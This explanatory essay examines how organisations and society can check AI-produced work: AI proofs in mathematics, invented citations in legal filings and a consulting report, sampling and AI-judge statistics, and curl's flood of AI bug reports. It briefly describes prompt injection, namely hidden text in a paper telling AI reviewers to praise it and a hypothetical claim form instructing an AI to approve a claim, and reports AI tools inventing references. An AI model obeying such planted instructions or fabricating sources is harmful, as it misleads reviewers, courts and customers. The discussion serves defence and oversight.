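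Some of the missing information, such as which model wrote a proof, isn't needed to check whether the proof is correct. But OpenAI also claims that a single agent, working from a single prompt, produced nearly every paper. Even correct proofs would show very little about how much help the model had. Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat the claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

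### Has somebody already done it?

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom had missed. The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted the mistake and notes that finding those papers was still useful.

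Proof checking can't catch this kind of error, because Lean accepts a valid proof whether or not the theorem is new. A single earlier paper can show that a result is not new, but no search can rule one out, because the earlier work may be in another language or use different terms. A reviewer can search widely, with or without AI, and ask the people most likely to know of earlier work.

A theorem can be true and new and still depend on somebody else's idea. One result in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions. Scientific American reports that the paper presented the proof's central argument as original, though the argument had first appeared in a 2016 paper by a mathematician named Miller and a collaborator. Readers of OpenAI's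 paper wouldn't learn where the idea came from.

Ideas that haven't appeared in print can be even harder to trace. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were close to a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem when OpenAI began its attempt. They had been using AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot. Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew more about their approach than it has admitted. OpenAI denies having seen their work before they released it, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. An investigator couldn't settle this from the finished proof and would need the training data and the agents' logs.

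The same problem can arise in biology. Suppose a research group discusses its unpublished work on an enzyme with an AI system, and the system's developer later announces that the system helped discover that enzyme. Showing in a laboratory that the enzyme works wouldn't establish who discovered it. A reviewer would need dated laboratory records and the full conversations with the model to establish that.

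Checking whether a reference exists is easier, yet more papers now contain invented references. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, Retraction Watch reports. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

### Verified in a day

Mathematicians can now establish that some results are true much faster than they can understand them. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof, which he had found with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean.

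The next day, the organisation that develops Lean and another that supports its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. They also worked from an exported copy, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. These precautions were sensible after the summer's kernel bugs. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

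As with Fermat's Last Theorem, people had to check the statement but not the proof. No person could read all 17 million lines, and Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand all the arguments. The Clay Institute will consider awarding the prize only after the proof has been published, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

Six months earlier, experts still checked a major AI proof by reading it. In May, OpenAI privately sent mathematicians its model's solution to a problem about distances between points that Erdős posed in 1946. Nine of them wrote a 19-page companion paper, according to Noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Checking a proof by reading it takes expert time and doesn't always work for long proofs. Thomas Hales's proof about the densest way to pack spheres relied on extensive computer calculations, and referees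 spent years on it but couldn't certify all of it. Hales then turned to computer checking.

In October, OpenAI made its latest claim about a Millennium Prize problem, saying its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. This time it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, Hindustan Times reports. Unlike publishing hundreds of unverified manuscripts, this protects other mathematicians from spending months on a faulty proof. But until the committee releases it, five people have to find any errors that a whole field might have found. Publishing a proof clearly marked as unchecked would let specialists decide whether to read it.

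### When there is no proof to check

Most research produces evidence from experiments, and no program can confirm that a conclusion about the world follows from a set of measurements. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The original researchers may have preferred their own approach, but they were unusually well placed to judge because they had already worked on the same questions.

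When an AI is tested on questions whose answers are known but unpublished, it can't have seen the answers, and reviewers can compare its work with them. First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, used ten research problems in mathematics written by experts. At least a couple had been open for years before the experts solved them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that even with these problems, it is hard to establish whether an attempt is correct without expert review. The problems also stop being useful once their solutions enter a model's training data.

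In a held-out test, the researcher sets some data aside, develops a method on the rest, and uses the reserved part only for the final measurement. This is especially important for agents, which can try hundreds of ideas and report the best. Suppose a model gets 70 per cent of questions right, and an agent tries 200 changes to it, scoring each one on a separate random sample of 1,000 questions. If none of the changes affects the model's accuracy, the best one will still appear to raise the score by about four percentage points through luck alone, but its expected gain on fresh questions is zero.

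Reserving data leaves the researcher with less to work with, and each use of the reserved data makes it less trustworthy. If the agent sees the final score and tries again, the reserved data becomes part of the search. Reserved data also has the same faults as the data it came from. If every X-ray in a collection came from one hospital, a method can do well on the reserved images and fail at another hospital.

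Rerunning the same code on the same data can reveal a calculation error or an invented number. Replication goes further by repeating the study with new data. Suppose agents test 1,000 ideas, of which 50 are right, with experiments that detect 80 per cent of real effects and give a false positive for 5 per cent of wrong ideas. They will report about 40 real effects and 48 false ones, so about 54 per cent of their discoveries will be wrong. If an independent team repeats those 88 experiments with the same error rates, about 32 real effects and two or three false ones will pass both times, which reduces the share of wrong results to about 7 per cent.

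The second round is much smaller than the first, but it also loses eight real effects. If each experiment takes a technician a week, the second round will take one person well over a year. The calculation assumes that errors in the two rounds are independent, but a second agent that uses the same faulty instrument or reuses the first agent's code may reproduce a false result.

In biology, researchers often have to confirm a prediction in the laboratory before anyone can replicate the result. For example, an AI system might predict from a gene that its protein breaks up a certain molecule. To test this, biologists have to make the protein, add it to the molecule and measure what happens. They also run the test without the protein, in case the molecule breaks up by itself, and with a disabled version of the protein, in case something else in the sample is responsible. A failed test doesn't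 necessarily refute the prediction, because the protein may have folded wrongly or need different conditions. Ruling this out may take weeks, even if the AI system made the prediction quickly.

In peer review, a journal asks other researchers to assess a paper. They mostly read the paper and don't usually do any of this work, so they can miss problems in the underlying data. In one case described by Retraction Watch, a psychologist noticed that the bars in a published chart didn't match their labels. The journal retracted the paper after its author refused to share the data.

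Reviewers who have an AI system read papers for them add another weakness, because a paper can contain hidden instructions to the AI. A different paper included an instruction, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph behind them, telling any AI reviewer to give it a good review. The publisher retracted that paper too, but only after it had appeared in the journal.

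## How should an organisation decide what to check, and how much?

In April 2026 the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a federal bankruptcy judge for a filing that contained invented case citations. Opposing counsel, Boies Schiller Flexner, caught them after Sullivan & Cromwell's own review had missed them (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Sullivan & Cromwell had an AI policy and a procedure for reviewing citations, but neither kept errors out of a court motion. The firm's letter to the judge, covered in Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026), describes two compulsory training modules, a record of who had completed them, and an instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". The people who prepared the motion didn't follow the policy, and the citation review missed both the AI's errors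 and some that people had apparently made. The firm made about 40 corrections to the motion and related documents, which had included quotations that don't appear in the cited cases.

The firm lacked a control that could stop the filing. It could have refused to file until a second lawyer had opened every cited case and signed a list to confirm it. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm was considering improvements to its training and review. More training alone would probably not have been enough, because a training record shows that a lawyer has learned the rule, but not that anybody applied it to this motion.

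Deloitte Australia had a similar failure in 2025, in a 237-page report for the government on a system that automates welfare penalties. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited a law professor with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). The book doesn't exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

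AI introduced these errors at the end of the project. In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte says staff had already finished the review when they used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. They checked the output and corrected some errors, but missed others. Deloitte's chief executive later apologised, saying that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte (2025)).

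The team seems to have treated the task as formatting, although a model that completes a citation can invent one. Deloitte needed to check every reference after the last AI step. Looking up each title would have exposed the invented books, but not every fault. According to a journalist's enquiry released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the report cited a real article, under the wrong title, to support a point about software design. The article is an argument against excessive conditions on welfare.

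Deloitte's Chief Risk Officer then directed an independent review, and the firm delivered a corrected report in September. The department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026, so the reviewers apparently missed something too.

### Sorting the work

Neither failure means people should read everything an AI system writes. In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey calculates the gain from AI as the time it saves on a draft minus the time people spend making sure they can trust the draft. He expects the gain to be largest where errors do little harm and output is easy to test.

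An organisation can therefore sort its work by how much harm an error would do, whether it could be undone, and how easy it would be to find. The table shows how a hypothetical insurer might treat the 10,000 AI-drafted letters it sends each month. It also includes one kind of work that the insurer keeps for its staff.

| Work | Can the insurer undo an error? | Cheapest reliable check | Treatment |
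|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 letters confirming a change of details | Yes, with a second letter | Reading the letter, which costs more than most errors | Read a random sample |
| 1,800 letters stating a payout | Usually | A program that compares the sum with the claim record | Check every letter automatically |
| 200 letters refusing a claim | Not if the customer gives up | A specialist reads the claim and the policy | Check every letter by hand |
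| Decisions on disputed injury claims | Often not | Assessing the whole claim again | Don't delegate to AI |

The last row follows from Frey's calculation. If checking a decision means repeating all the work, an AI draft saves nothing and may also bias the person who repeats the work.

Timing a check on an easy example can make checking seem quicker than it usually is. Myers (2026), in *Cheap AI Output Can Still Be Expensive Work. Here's How to Tell*, recommends timing a hard case and writing down in advance who will check the work, how long they should need and what happens if the work fails. Myers owns a firm that helps businesses adopt AI, so he has an interest in the subject, but a company could follow this advice with very little effort.

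### Who checks, and who acts on the result

The person or system that produced a piece of work shouldn't be the only one to check it. The checker also needs separate access to the facts. If the insurer's specialist sees only the AI's summary of a claim, she can't tell what the summary left out. Myers suggests giving reviewers the original documents and asking them to name the decisive evidence before they see the AI's recommendation.

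When Sumner translated Bun, he divided these duties by having separate copies of Claude review the AI-written code. Those copies probably tended to miss some of the same mistakes as the copy that wrote it. The test suite was a more independent check because it was written before the translation.

A check is useless if nobody acts on what it finds. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe their company's AI agent for ordering food and drink. An AI judge graded 220 of the agent's test conversations and noted a suspected bug in 125. All 220 still passed the final check, the only one that could block anything. That check looked for crashes, missing replies and breaches of a few fixed rules, and it wasn't connected to the judge's grades. The judge's grading guide also had no category for mistakes with a customer's basket or order confirmation, so the judge recorded nearly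 all of them as problems of "brand voice".

Each kind of work therefore needs a named person who has to respond when a check fails and has the time and authority to stop the work. Making someone responsible achieves little if they don't have time to check. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that, in a Delaware case, three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities. One of them said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility anyway. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against only the other two. The third lawyer's name on the brief did not protect the court, because he had no real chance to check it.

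### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the insurer's staff pick 300 letters at random, read them and find no errors. If 1 per cent of all letters were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 4.9 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). The insurer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, but not that it is zero.

A sample of *n* items with no errors puts the error rate below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The same rule applies to a checker's catch rate. Zhang and colleagues report a batch in which the final check caught none of 23 defects that people had confirmed, so it might catch at most about 13 per cent of such defects.

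Stronger claims need much larger samples. As with random tests of a program, ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean results. For the insurer, that is every letter it sends in three months. A sample with errors supports a weaker claim than a clean one. With three errors in 300 letters, the best estimate of the error rate is 1 per cent, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.6 per cent.

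The total number of letters hardly affects how large a sample is needed, as long as the sample is a small part of that total. Finding no errors in a sample of 300 gives about as much assurance for 100,000 letters as for 10,000. But the sample has to be random. If staff read the first 300 letters of the month, they learn nothing about a fault that appears only at the end. Staff also miss some errors in the letters they read. If they notice 70 per cent of errors and find none in a sample of 300, they can conclude only that the true error rate is below about 1.4 per cent.

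An organisation also has to decide in advance how many samples it will take. If 1 per cent of letters are wrong, a manager who keeps drawing samples of 300 until one has no errors has about a 22 per cent chance of finding one within five tries. Reporting only that sample would be misleading.

### Correcting an AI judge's count

An AI judge can grade all 10,000 letters, but the share it flags is not the share that is wrong, because it misses some errors and flags some good letters. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 corrects for both. Let *F* be the share of letters the judge flags, *s* the share of wrong letters it flags, and *c* the share of good letters it clears. Then

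error rate = (*F* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

If the judge flags 12 per cent of letters, catches 80 per cent of errors and clears 95 per cent of good letters, the error rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or about 9.3 per cent. In a month's 10,000 letters, about 933 are wrong. The judge flags about 747 of those and 453 good ones, which leaves about 187 wrong letters among the 8,800 it clears.

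To find *s* and *c*, people have to grade some of the same letters. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to account for the uncertainty in those two rates. In one of its examples, which uses a fairly weak judge, a 95 per cent interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 human-graded items, however many items the judge grades.

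With too few human grades, the formula can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three examples to estimate one of the judge's rates from on a film dataset, and three of the four corrected figures were negative. The formula also can't help when a judge flags nothing, as with the final check on the ordering agent, because there is no count to correct.

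The correction also assumes that *s* and *c* stay the same across all the work. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. The judge had correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones, and the researchers applied those rates to 65,704 pairs. They acknowledge that they did not test the rates on pairs where people wrote both comments.

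That assumption can fail badly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions. Both AI judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. When a judge's rates from one model were used to correct its grades for both models, the corrected grades could rank the less accurate model higher with high confidence. The insurer should therefore have people grade a new set of letters whenever it changes the drafting model or the judge.

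### Combining many AI grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is another way to correct an AI judge's overall count, without estimating *s* and *c*. The judge grades everything, people grade a random sample, and the difference between the judge's and people's grades on that sample shows how far off the overall count is.

Suppose the judge flags 12 per cent of the insurer's letters. In a random sample of 500, it flags 60, while people checking the same letters find 46 wrong. The judge's count is too high by 14 in 500, or 2.8 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 12 − 2.8 = 9.2 per cent. A poor judge makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. A refined version of the method, PPI++, gives the AI grades less weight when they agree poorly with the human ones.

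The table gives approximate 95 per cent margins for the insurer, using the judge from the last example and 500 letters that people have graded.

| Method | Margin around the estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| Human grades alone | ±2.5 points |
| AI flags, corrected with *s* and *c* from the same 500 letters | ±2.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.3 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.9 points |

Without the judge, people would have to grade about 870 letters to get a margin of 1.9 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than ignoring the judge. This fits *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than that correction in large samples.

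The older formula still has one advantage. Lee and colleagues point out that it stays accurate when the human-graded items come from a different mix of work, as long as the judge's error rates haven't changed. An insurer could therefore use its graded letters from last year, whereas prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the current ones. Given Fiedler's results, a new sample is the safer choice if the insurer can afford it.

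### The cost of checking 10,000 letters

An estimate of the error rate helps an organisation decide what to read. Suppose the samples give the insurer the error rates in the table below. A letter about details or a payout takes six minutes to check, which costs £4. A refusal takes a specialist 45 minutes, which costs £60. Reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors in what they read.

| Letters | Wrong letters | Cost of one error | Cost of all errors | Cost of reading every letter | Saving from reading every letter |
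|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 confirmations | 800 | £5 | £4,000 | £32,000 | £3,200 |
| 1,800 payouts | 126 | £150 | £18,900 | £7,200 | £15,120 |
| 200 refusals | 7 | £5,000 | £35,000 | £12,000 | £28,000 |
| Total | 933 | | £57,900 | £51,200 | £46,320 |

Reading every letter would cost the insurer £62,780, which is more than reading none would cost. The checks would cost £51,200, and the errors that reviewers missed would cost another £11,580. Reading a type of letter is worthwhile when its error rate, multiplied by the share of errors caught and the cost of an error, is more than the cost of reading one letter. Refusals easily meet this condition, but confirmations don't.

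Reading every payout letter is also worth the cost, until the insurer adds a cheaper check. Suppose a program that compares each sum with the claim record costs £500 a month and catches 90 of the 126 errors. The remaining 36 errors cost £5,400, so it is no longer worth spending £7,200 to read all 1,800 letters. If the AI judge is as accurate on these letters as on the rest, it will flag about 117 of them. Reading only those costs less than £500 and finds about 23 of the 36 errors.

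The insurer could therefore read every refusal, use the program and the judge on payout letters, and grade a random sample of 500 letters each month. Including the cost of the remaining errors, the total would be about £28,000 a month, less than half the cost of doing nothing.

It would also leave 800 wrong confirmations a month, which may be hard to defend. The insurer should also count other people's losses, such as the half-hour a customer spends on the phone, which the £5 leaves out. At £50 an error, reading every confirmation would break even. But the sample may point to a cheaper remedy. If most of the wrong letters have the same fault, such as an old address taken from the wrong database, the insurer can correct the cause once.

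The plan also shows which checks will limit growth. If the insurer doubles its output, a sample of 500 is still large enough, but the specialists need 300 hours a month for refusals instead of 150. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* reports similar advice from the economist Christian Catalini and his co-authors, that companies should expand automation only as fast as they can trust it. For the insurer, that means hiring more specialists before it sends more refusals.

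### Deciding when to stop

A stopping rule specifies in advance which result will halt the work. Without one, a manager with a deadline can explain away each bad sample.

Suppose staff read 100 randomly chosen confirmations a week and expect ten errors. The insurer could stop sending AI-drafted confirmations whenever staff find 18 or more. If the true error rate is still 10 per cent, they will find that many by chance in about one week in a hundred. If the rate has doubled, the insurer will stop sending them in the first week about 73 per cent of the time, and within two weeks about 93 per cent of the time. A lower limit would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

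One serious error can be enough reason to pause refusals. If a letter rejects a claim under a policy clause that doesn't exist, the insurer should hold the other refusals until someone knows how the error happened. The rule for pausing also has to specify who can restart the work and on what evidence. Otherwise, the pause may end as soon as somebody complains about the backlog.

### Rare disasters and adversaries

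Random samples are good for measuring common errors but nearly useless for finding very rare ones. Suppose one letter in 100,000 includes another customer's medical file, and each such letter costs the insurer £1 million. The average cost is £100,000 a month, more than all the errors in the table combined. Someone who reads 500 random letters a month has only about a 6 per cent chance of finding such a letter in a year.

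The insurer has to look for such errors directly. It can ask what the worst possible letter would be and how the system could send it. The answer may suggest a limit that applies to every letter, such as denying the drafting system access to other customers' files, or blocking any attachment whose customer number doesn't match the address.

Samples are also a poor guide to what an adversary will do. A fraudster might hide an instruction for the AI system in a claim form, telling it to approve the claim. Last month's sample can't reveal this trick if nobody tried it last month, and once it works, the fraudster will use it again and share it with others. The insurer can pay people to attempt such attacks before a fraudster does, and can cap the amount it pays out without a person's approval. Random selection still helps against anyone inside the process if the insurer picks the letters after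 they are finished, because neither an employee nor an AI system can then know in advance which ones somebody will read.

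## What would give a society enough capacity to check?

An insurer that wants to send more letters refusing claims can hire more specialists to check them. If every insurer does this at once, they compete for the same specialists, and training new ones takes years. A society's checking capacity therefore depends on things no single firm controls, such as how many people learn the work, which tools they share and who pays for the harm when work goes unchecked.

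### Two costs that move apart

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built an economic model of this problem. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The model gives every task two costs. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result depends on people:

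cost of checking = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the time before a mistake would show, and *S* is the experts' stock of experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, and a bad investment only after years. A long delay raises the cost even if the expert spends only an hour reading, because somebody has to be responsible for the result until the outcome is known.

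In the model, a firm automates a task when that costs less than paying a person. It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than the most it is willing to pay for safety. These two limits divide all work into four zones.

| Zone | Automating | Checking | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Cheap | Affordable | Code that has a thorough test suite |
| Runaway risk | Cheap | Too costly | A ten-year business strategy |
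| Human artisan | Costly | Affordable | Repairing a leaking roof |
| Pure tacit | Costly | Too costly | Rebuilding trust between two feuding departments |

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose these shares are 60 and 50 per cent, so the gap is ten points. If only 30 per cent of tasks are in both groups, the other 30 per cent that AI can do cheaply are too costly to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the size of this last group, rather than the gap, drives the risk.

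### Why skipping the check can pay

Suppose a firm sells tax returns prepared by AI. One return in 100 contains an error that costs the customer £5,000, so the average loss is £50 per return. A check costs £30 and catches 80 per cent of the errors, which cuts the average loss to £10. Checking is worthwhile for everyone taken together, because it lowers the average total cost per return from £50 to £40.

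But if customers recover only half their losses from the firm, an unchecked return costs the firm £25 in compensation, while a checked one costs it £30 for the check and £5 in compensation. The firm saves £10 by not checking, and its customers lose an extra £20.

Catalini and colleagues call the harm from unchecked work a "Trojan Horse" externality (an externality is a harm that falls on someone other than whoever causes it). They give two more reasons why firms check too little. A firm that develops a good check bears the whole cost, while its competitors share the benefit. And if buyers can't tell whether work has been checked, they won't pay more for checked work, so cheaper, unchecked work displaces it.

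### Fewer juniors now, fewer checkers later

People usually learn to judge work by doing it. A junior accountant who has prepared 500 tax returns knows what a wrong one looks like. If AI prepares the returns, firms have less reason to hire juniors, and in 15 years there may be too few senior accountants who can check the AI. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. In the simplest version of their model, experience settles at

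*S* = (time spent on the work + time spent on simulated practice) / *d*

where *d* is the share of experience that is lost each year. If people spend half their time on the work and *d* is 10 per cent, *S* settles at 5. If automation cuts that half to a fifth, *S* eventually falls to 2 and checking costs two and a half times as much. The fall is slow, though. After five years *S* is still about 3.8 and checking costs only about 31 per cent more, so a firm that has stopped hiring juniors may not notice the problem for years.

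Existing experts add to society's capacity to check AI work by training their replacements. When a senior accountant corrects an AI-prepared return, her correction becomes training data, and the next model's returns need less correction from her. She earns her fee either way, and refusing the work wouldn't help her much if other accountants accept it.

### How far to trust the model

Nobody has fitted this theory to data. Catalini and colleagues take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and only sketch several extensions. The widening gap follows largely from their assumptions, because in the core model more computing power makes automation cheaper but does not help with checking.

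Computing power has already made some checking much easier. A computer needs about six hours to confirm a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that no person could read. In one extension of the model, AI does the checking, and its cost falls as computing power grows. The extension also adds a penalty for mistakes that the checker and the producer share. It assumes this penalty is large but does not estimate it. Shared mistakes are common, but measurements suggest that a second AI checker still catches some mistakes that the first one misses.

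The risk zone may also be smaller than the model implies. If AI improves fastest at work that is easy to check, as Wei's verifier's rule predicts, relatively few tasks will be both easy to automate and hard to check. Catalini and colleagues cite a related argument by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise productivity by less than 0.53 per cent over ten years because tasks without an objective measure of success are hard to automate. They reply that such tasks are easy to fake. An AI can write a persuasive ten-year strategy even if it can't devise a good one, and the client may not find out for ten years. Their reply is good for strategies and reports but weaker where bad work soon loses customers.

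Some evidence suggests that AI is reducing junior employment. Catalini and colleagues cite a Stanford study that found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI replaces people's work, while employment held steady or grew where AI assists them. An August 2026 update put the relative fall at 19 per cent.

Factors other than AI could explain the study's finding. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic then cut back. Software development is highly exposed to AI but also sensitive to such changes, and employers often cut entry-level hiring first. The study compares workers within the same firms, which accounts for a firm-wide slump but not for a decision to shrink one department.

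Even if AI caused the whole gap, four-fifths of these jobs would remain. If practice fell permanently by 19 per cent, the cost of checking would eventually rise by about 23 per cent under the model's formula. That would be a real loss, but far short of the collapse Catalini and colleagues warn about.

### How curl's reviewers became overloaded

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. From April 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting security vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, reports in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that it paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years more than 15 per cent of reports were right, but from 2025 fewer than 5 per cent were. The team therefore had to read more than 20 reports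 to find a real vulnerability, compared with fewer than seven before. Many of the false reports were AI-written accounts of faults that didn't exist.

Stenberg stopped the payments at the end of January 2026. The number of reports then fell considerably, according to *Vývojáři jsou zahlcení*, an article on the Czech technology site Root.cz. But by May, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026), more than one a day was arriving, four to five times the rate of 2024.

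These reports were also much better. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, and that all of the hundreds received in recent months involved AI. Good reports take longer to deal with than obvious nonsense. In his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that each issue takes hours to days of work, and that duplicates are common because several people run the same tools.

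In November, a scanning service that Anthropic offers to open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team judged 5 to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, 3 not to be bugs, and 1 to be completely wrong. Following the last report's advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner was useful, since 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem. But people had to assess all 45 to find the 5 that mattered most, and two weeks later 11 of the bugs were still unfixed.

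Other volunteers and experts have had similar trouble. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that Lorenzo Stoakes gave up part of his reviewing because about half of what he saw was low-quality AI work. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has for decades offered at least $2.56 to the first person to report each error in his books. According to the Vietnamese report *AI khiến Donald Knuth quá tải* (2026), he has set aside reports sent after 25 November until he has updated his lists. Spot checks showed that most of the recent reports were about errors already found.

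Not every shared checker has been overloaded. In 2025, comparable bounty programmes, such as Ruby's and Node's, saw no meaningful increase in reports. curl also had little trouble with AI-written code changes, because about 200 automated jobs test each change before a person looks at it. The overload was worst where only a person could decide whether a report mattered.

### Liability and insurance

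The tax firm would start checking if it had to pay at least three-quarters of its customers' losses, because a check costs £30 and the £40 reduction in losses would then save the firm at least that much. In the model, liability works by raising the firm's checking budget.

Insurance can turn an uncertain future lawsuit into a bill that the firm pays now. An insurer covering all losses would charge about £50 for each unchecked return and £10 for each checked one, plus its own costs. Spending £30 to check a return would then save the firm £40 in premiums. But if the insurer couldn't tell which returns the firm had checked, it would have to charge the same for both, and the firm would again have no reason to check. In Farsight's interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini calls for standard incident reports and auditable logs so that insurers can price the risk.

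Penalties have a mixed record. Lawyers risk fines and embarrassment for invented citations, but these keep appearing in court filings. Such errors are unusually easy to prove, because anyone can look up a case. A customer harmed by bad advice may not find out for years, may not be able to show that AI caused the loss, and may find that the firm no longer exists. If each of a million customers loses £5, probably none will sue.

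Another risk is that, as Catalini and colleagues expect, the best experts will work for a few large companies that can afford to insure AI work, which would leave everyone else with unchecked work. Liability also has to fall on the right people. Open-source projects typically offer no guarantees, and a law that made curl's volunteers pay for its faults would probably leave it with fewer volunteers. Stenberg notes that some of the team already sell support under contracts that require secure releases. It seems more sensible to hold companies liable if they sell such contracts or build curl into their products.

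### Proof libraries, test sets and replication funds

Some checks only have to be built once. Anthropic's agents could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean partly because volunteers had spent years building Mathlib, which nobody had to buy or rewrite. A public test set can serve every company that makes the same kind of program, and a replication fund can pay laboratories to repeat experiments that journals and companies have little reason to repeat. Such tools are public goods because one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Companies will usually underfund them, which is why MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) lists checking infrastructure as a job for governments.

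Sharing tools and tests also has drawbacks. A fault in a shared tool affects everyone who relies on it, as the kernel bugs in Lean did. Models can learn a public test set's answers in training, so it would help to keep some tests private and replace them regularly, but somebody would have to pay for that every year.

Catalini and colleagues also expect openness to increase checking capacity, because many outsiders can examine an open system. In their formula, public scrutiny adds to a firm's own stock of experience. The events at curl suggest that scrutiny can also use up checking capacity, because thousands of people now have tools that find faults but only a small team can judge which faults matter.

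Funding therefore has to cover the people who assess and fix bugs as well as those who find them. The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared programme that paid more than $1.54 million from 2012, spent about 80 per cent of its payouts on discoveries and 20 per cent on support for fixes. According to Root.cz, HackerOne, which runs the programme, stopped accepting new reports in March 2026 because bugs were being found faster than they could be fixed. A new programme might reverse that split and spend most of its money on fixes. Stenberg has asked companies that use curl to fund more developers, but writes in *The pressure* that he does not expect anything significant to change.

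Projects can also reduce the work. curl now publishes reports of minor vulnerabilities early so outsiders can help assess them, and uses a stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability. The stricter standard saves time, but the team may dismiss a fault that an attacker later finds useful.

### Training people to check

If juniors no longer learn by doing routine work, somebody can pay them to practise checking. A trainee accountant could examine 500 returns in which a senior colleague had planted errors, and see the correct answer after each one. In *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, slides for a public meeting in California, Wu (2026) proposes supervised apprenticeships in checking. Simulated practice can also include rare disasters that a trainee might not meet in ten years of ordinary work, as flight simulators do for pilots.

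The model can be used to estimate how much time practice might take. In the example above, routine work fell from 50% of people's time to 20%. If practice is as good as real work, they can make up the lost experience by spending 30% of their time on it. If practice is only half as good, they need to spend 60%, which leaves 20% for checking.

How much practice helps will depend on the job. The searchers for rare targets improved mainly when the planted targets matched the real ones, so accountants who practise on planted arithmetic errors may still miss a new kind of tax fraud. Catalini and colleagues also point out that AI could take over any task that people can simulate perfectly, so practice would work best for the skills that people will soon stop needing.

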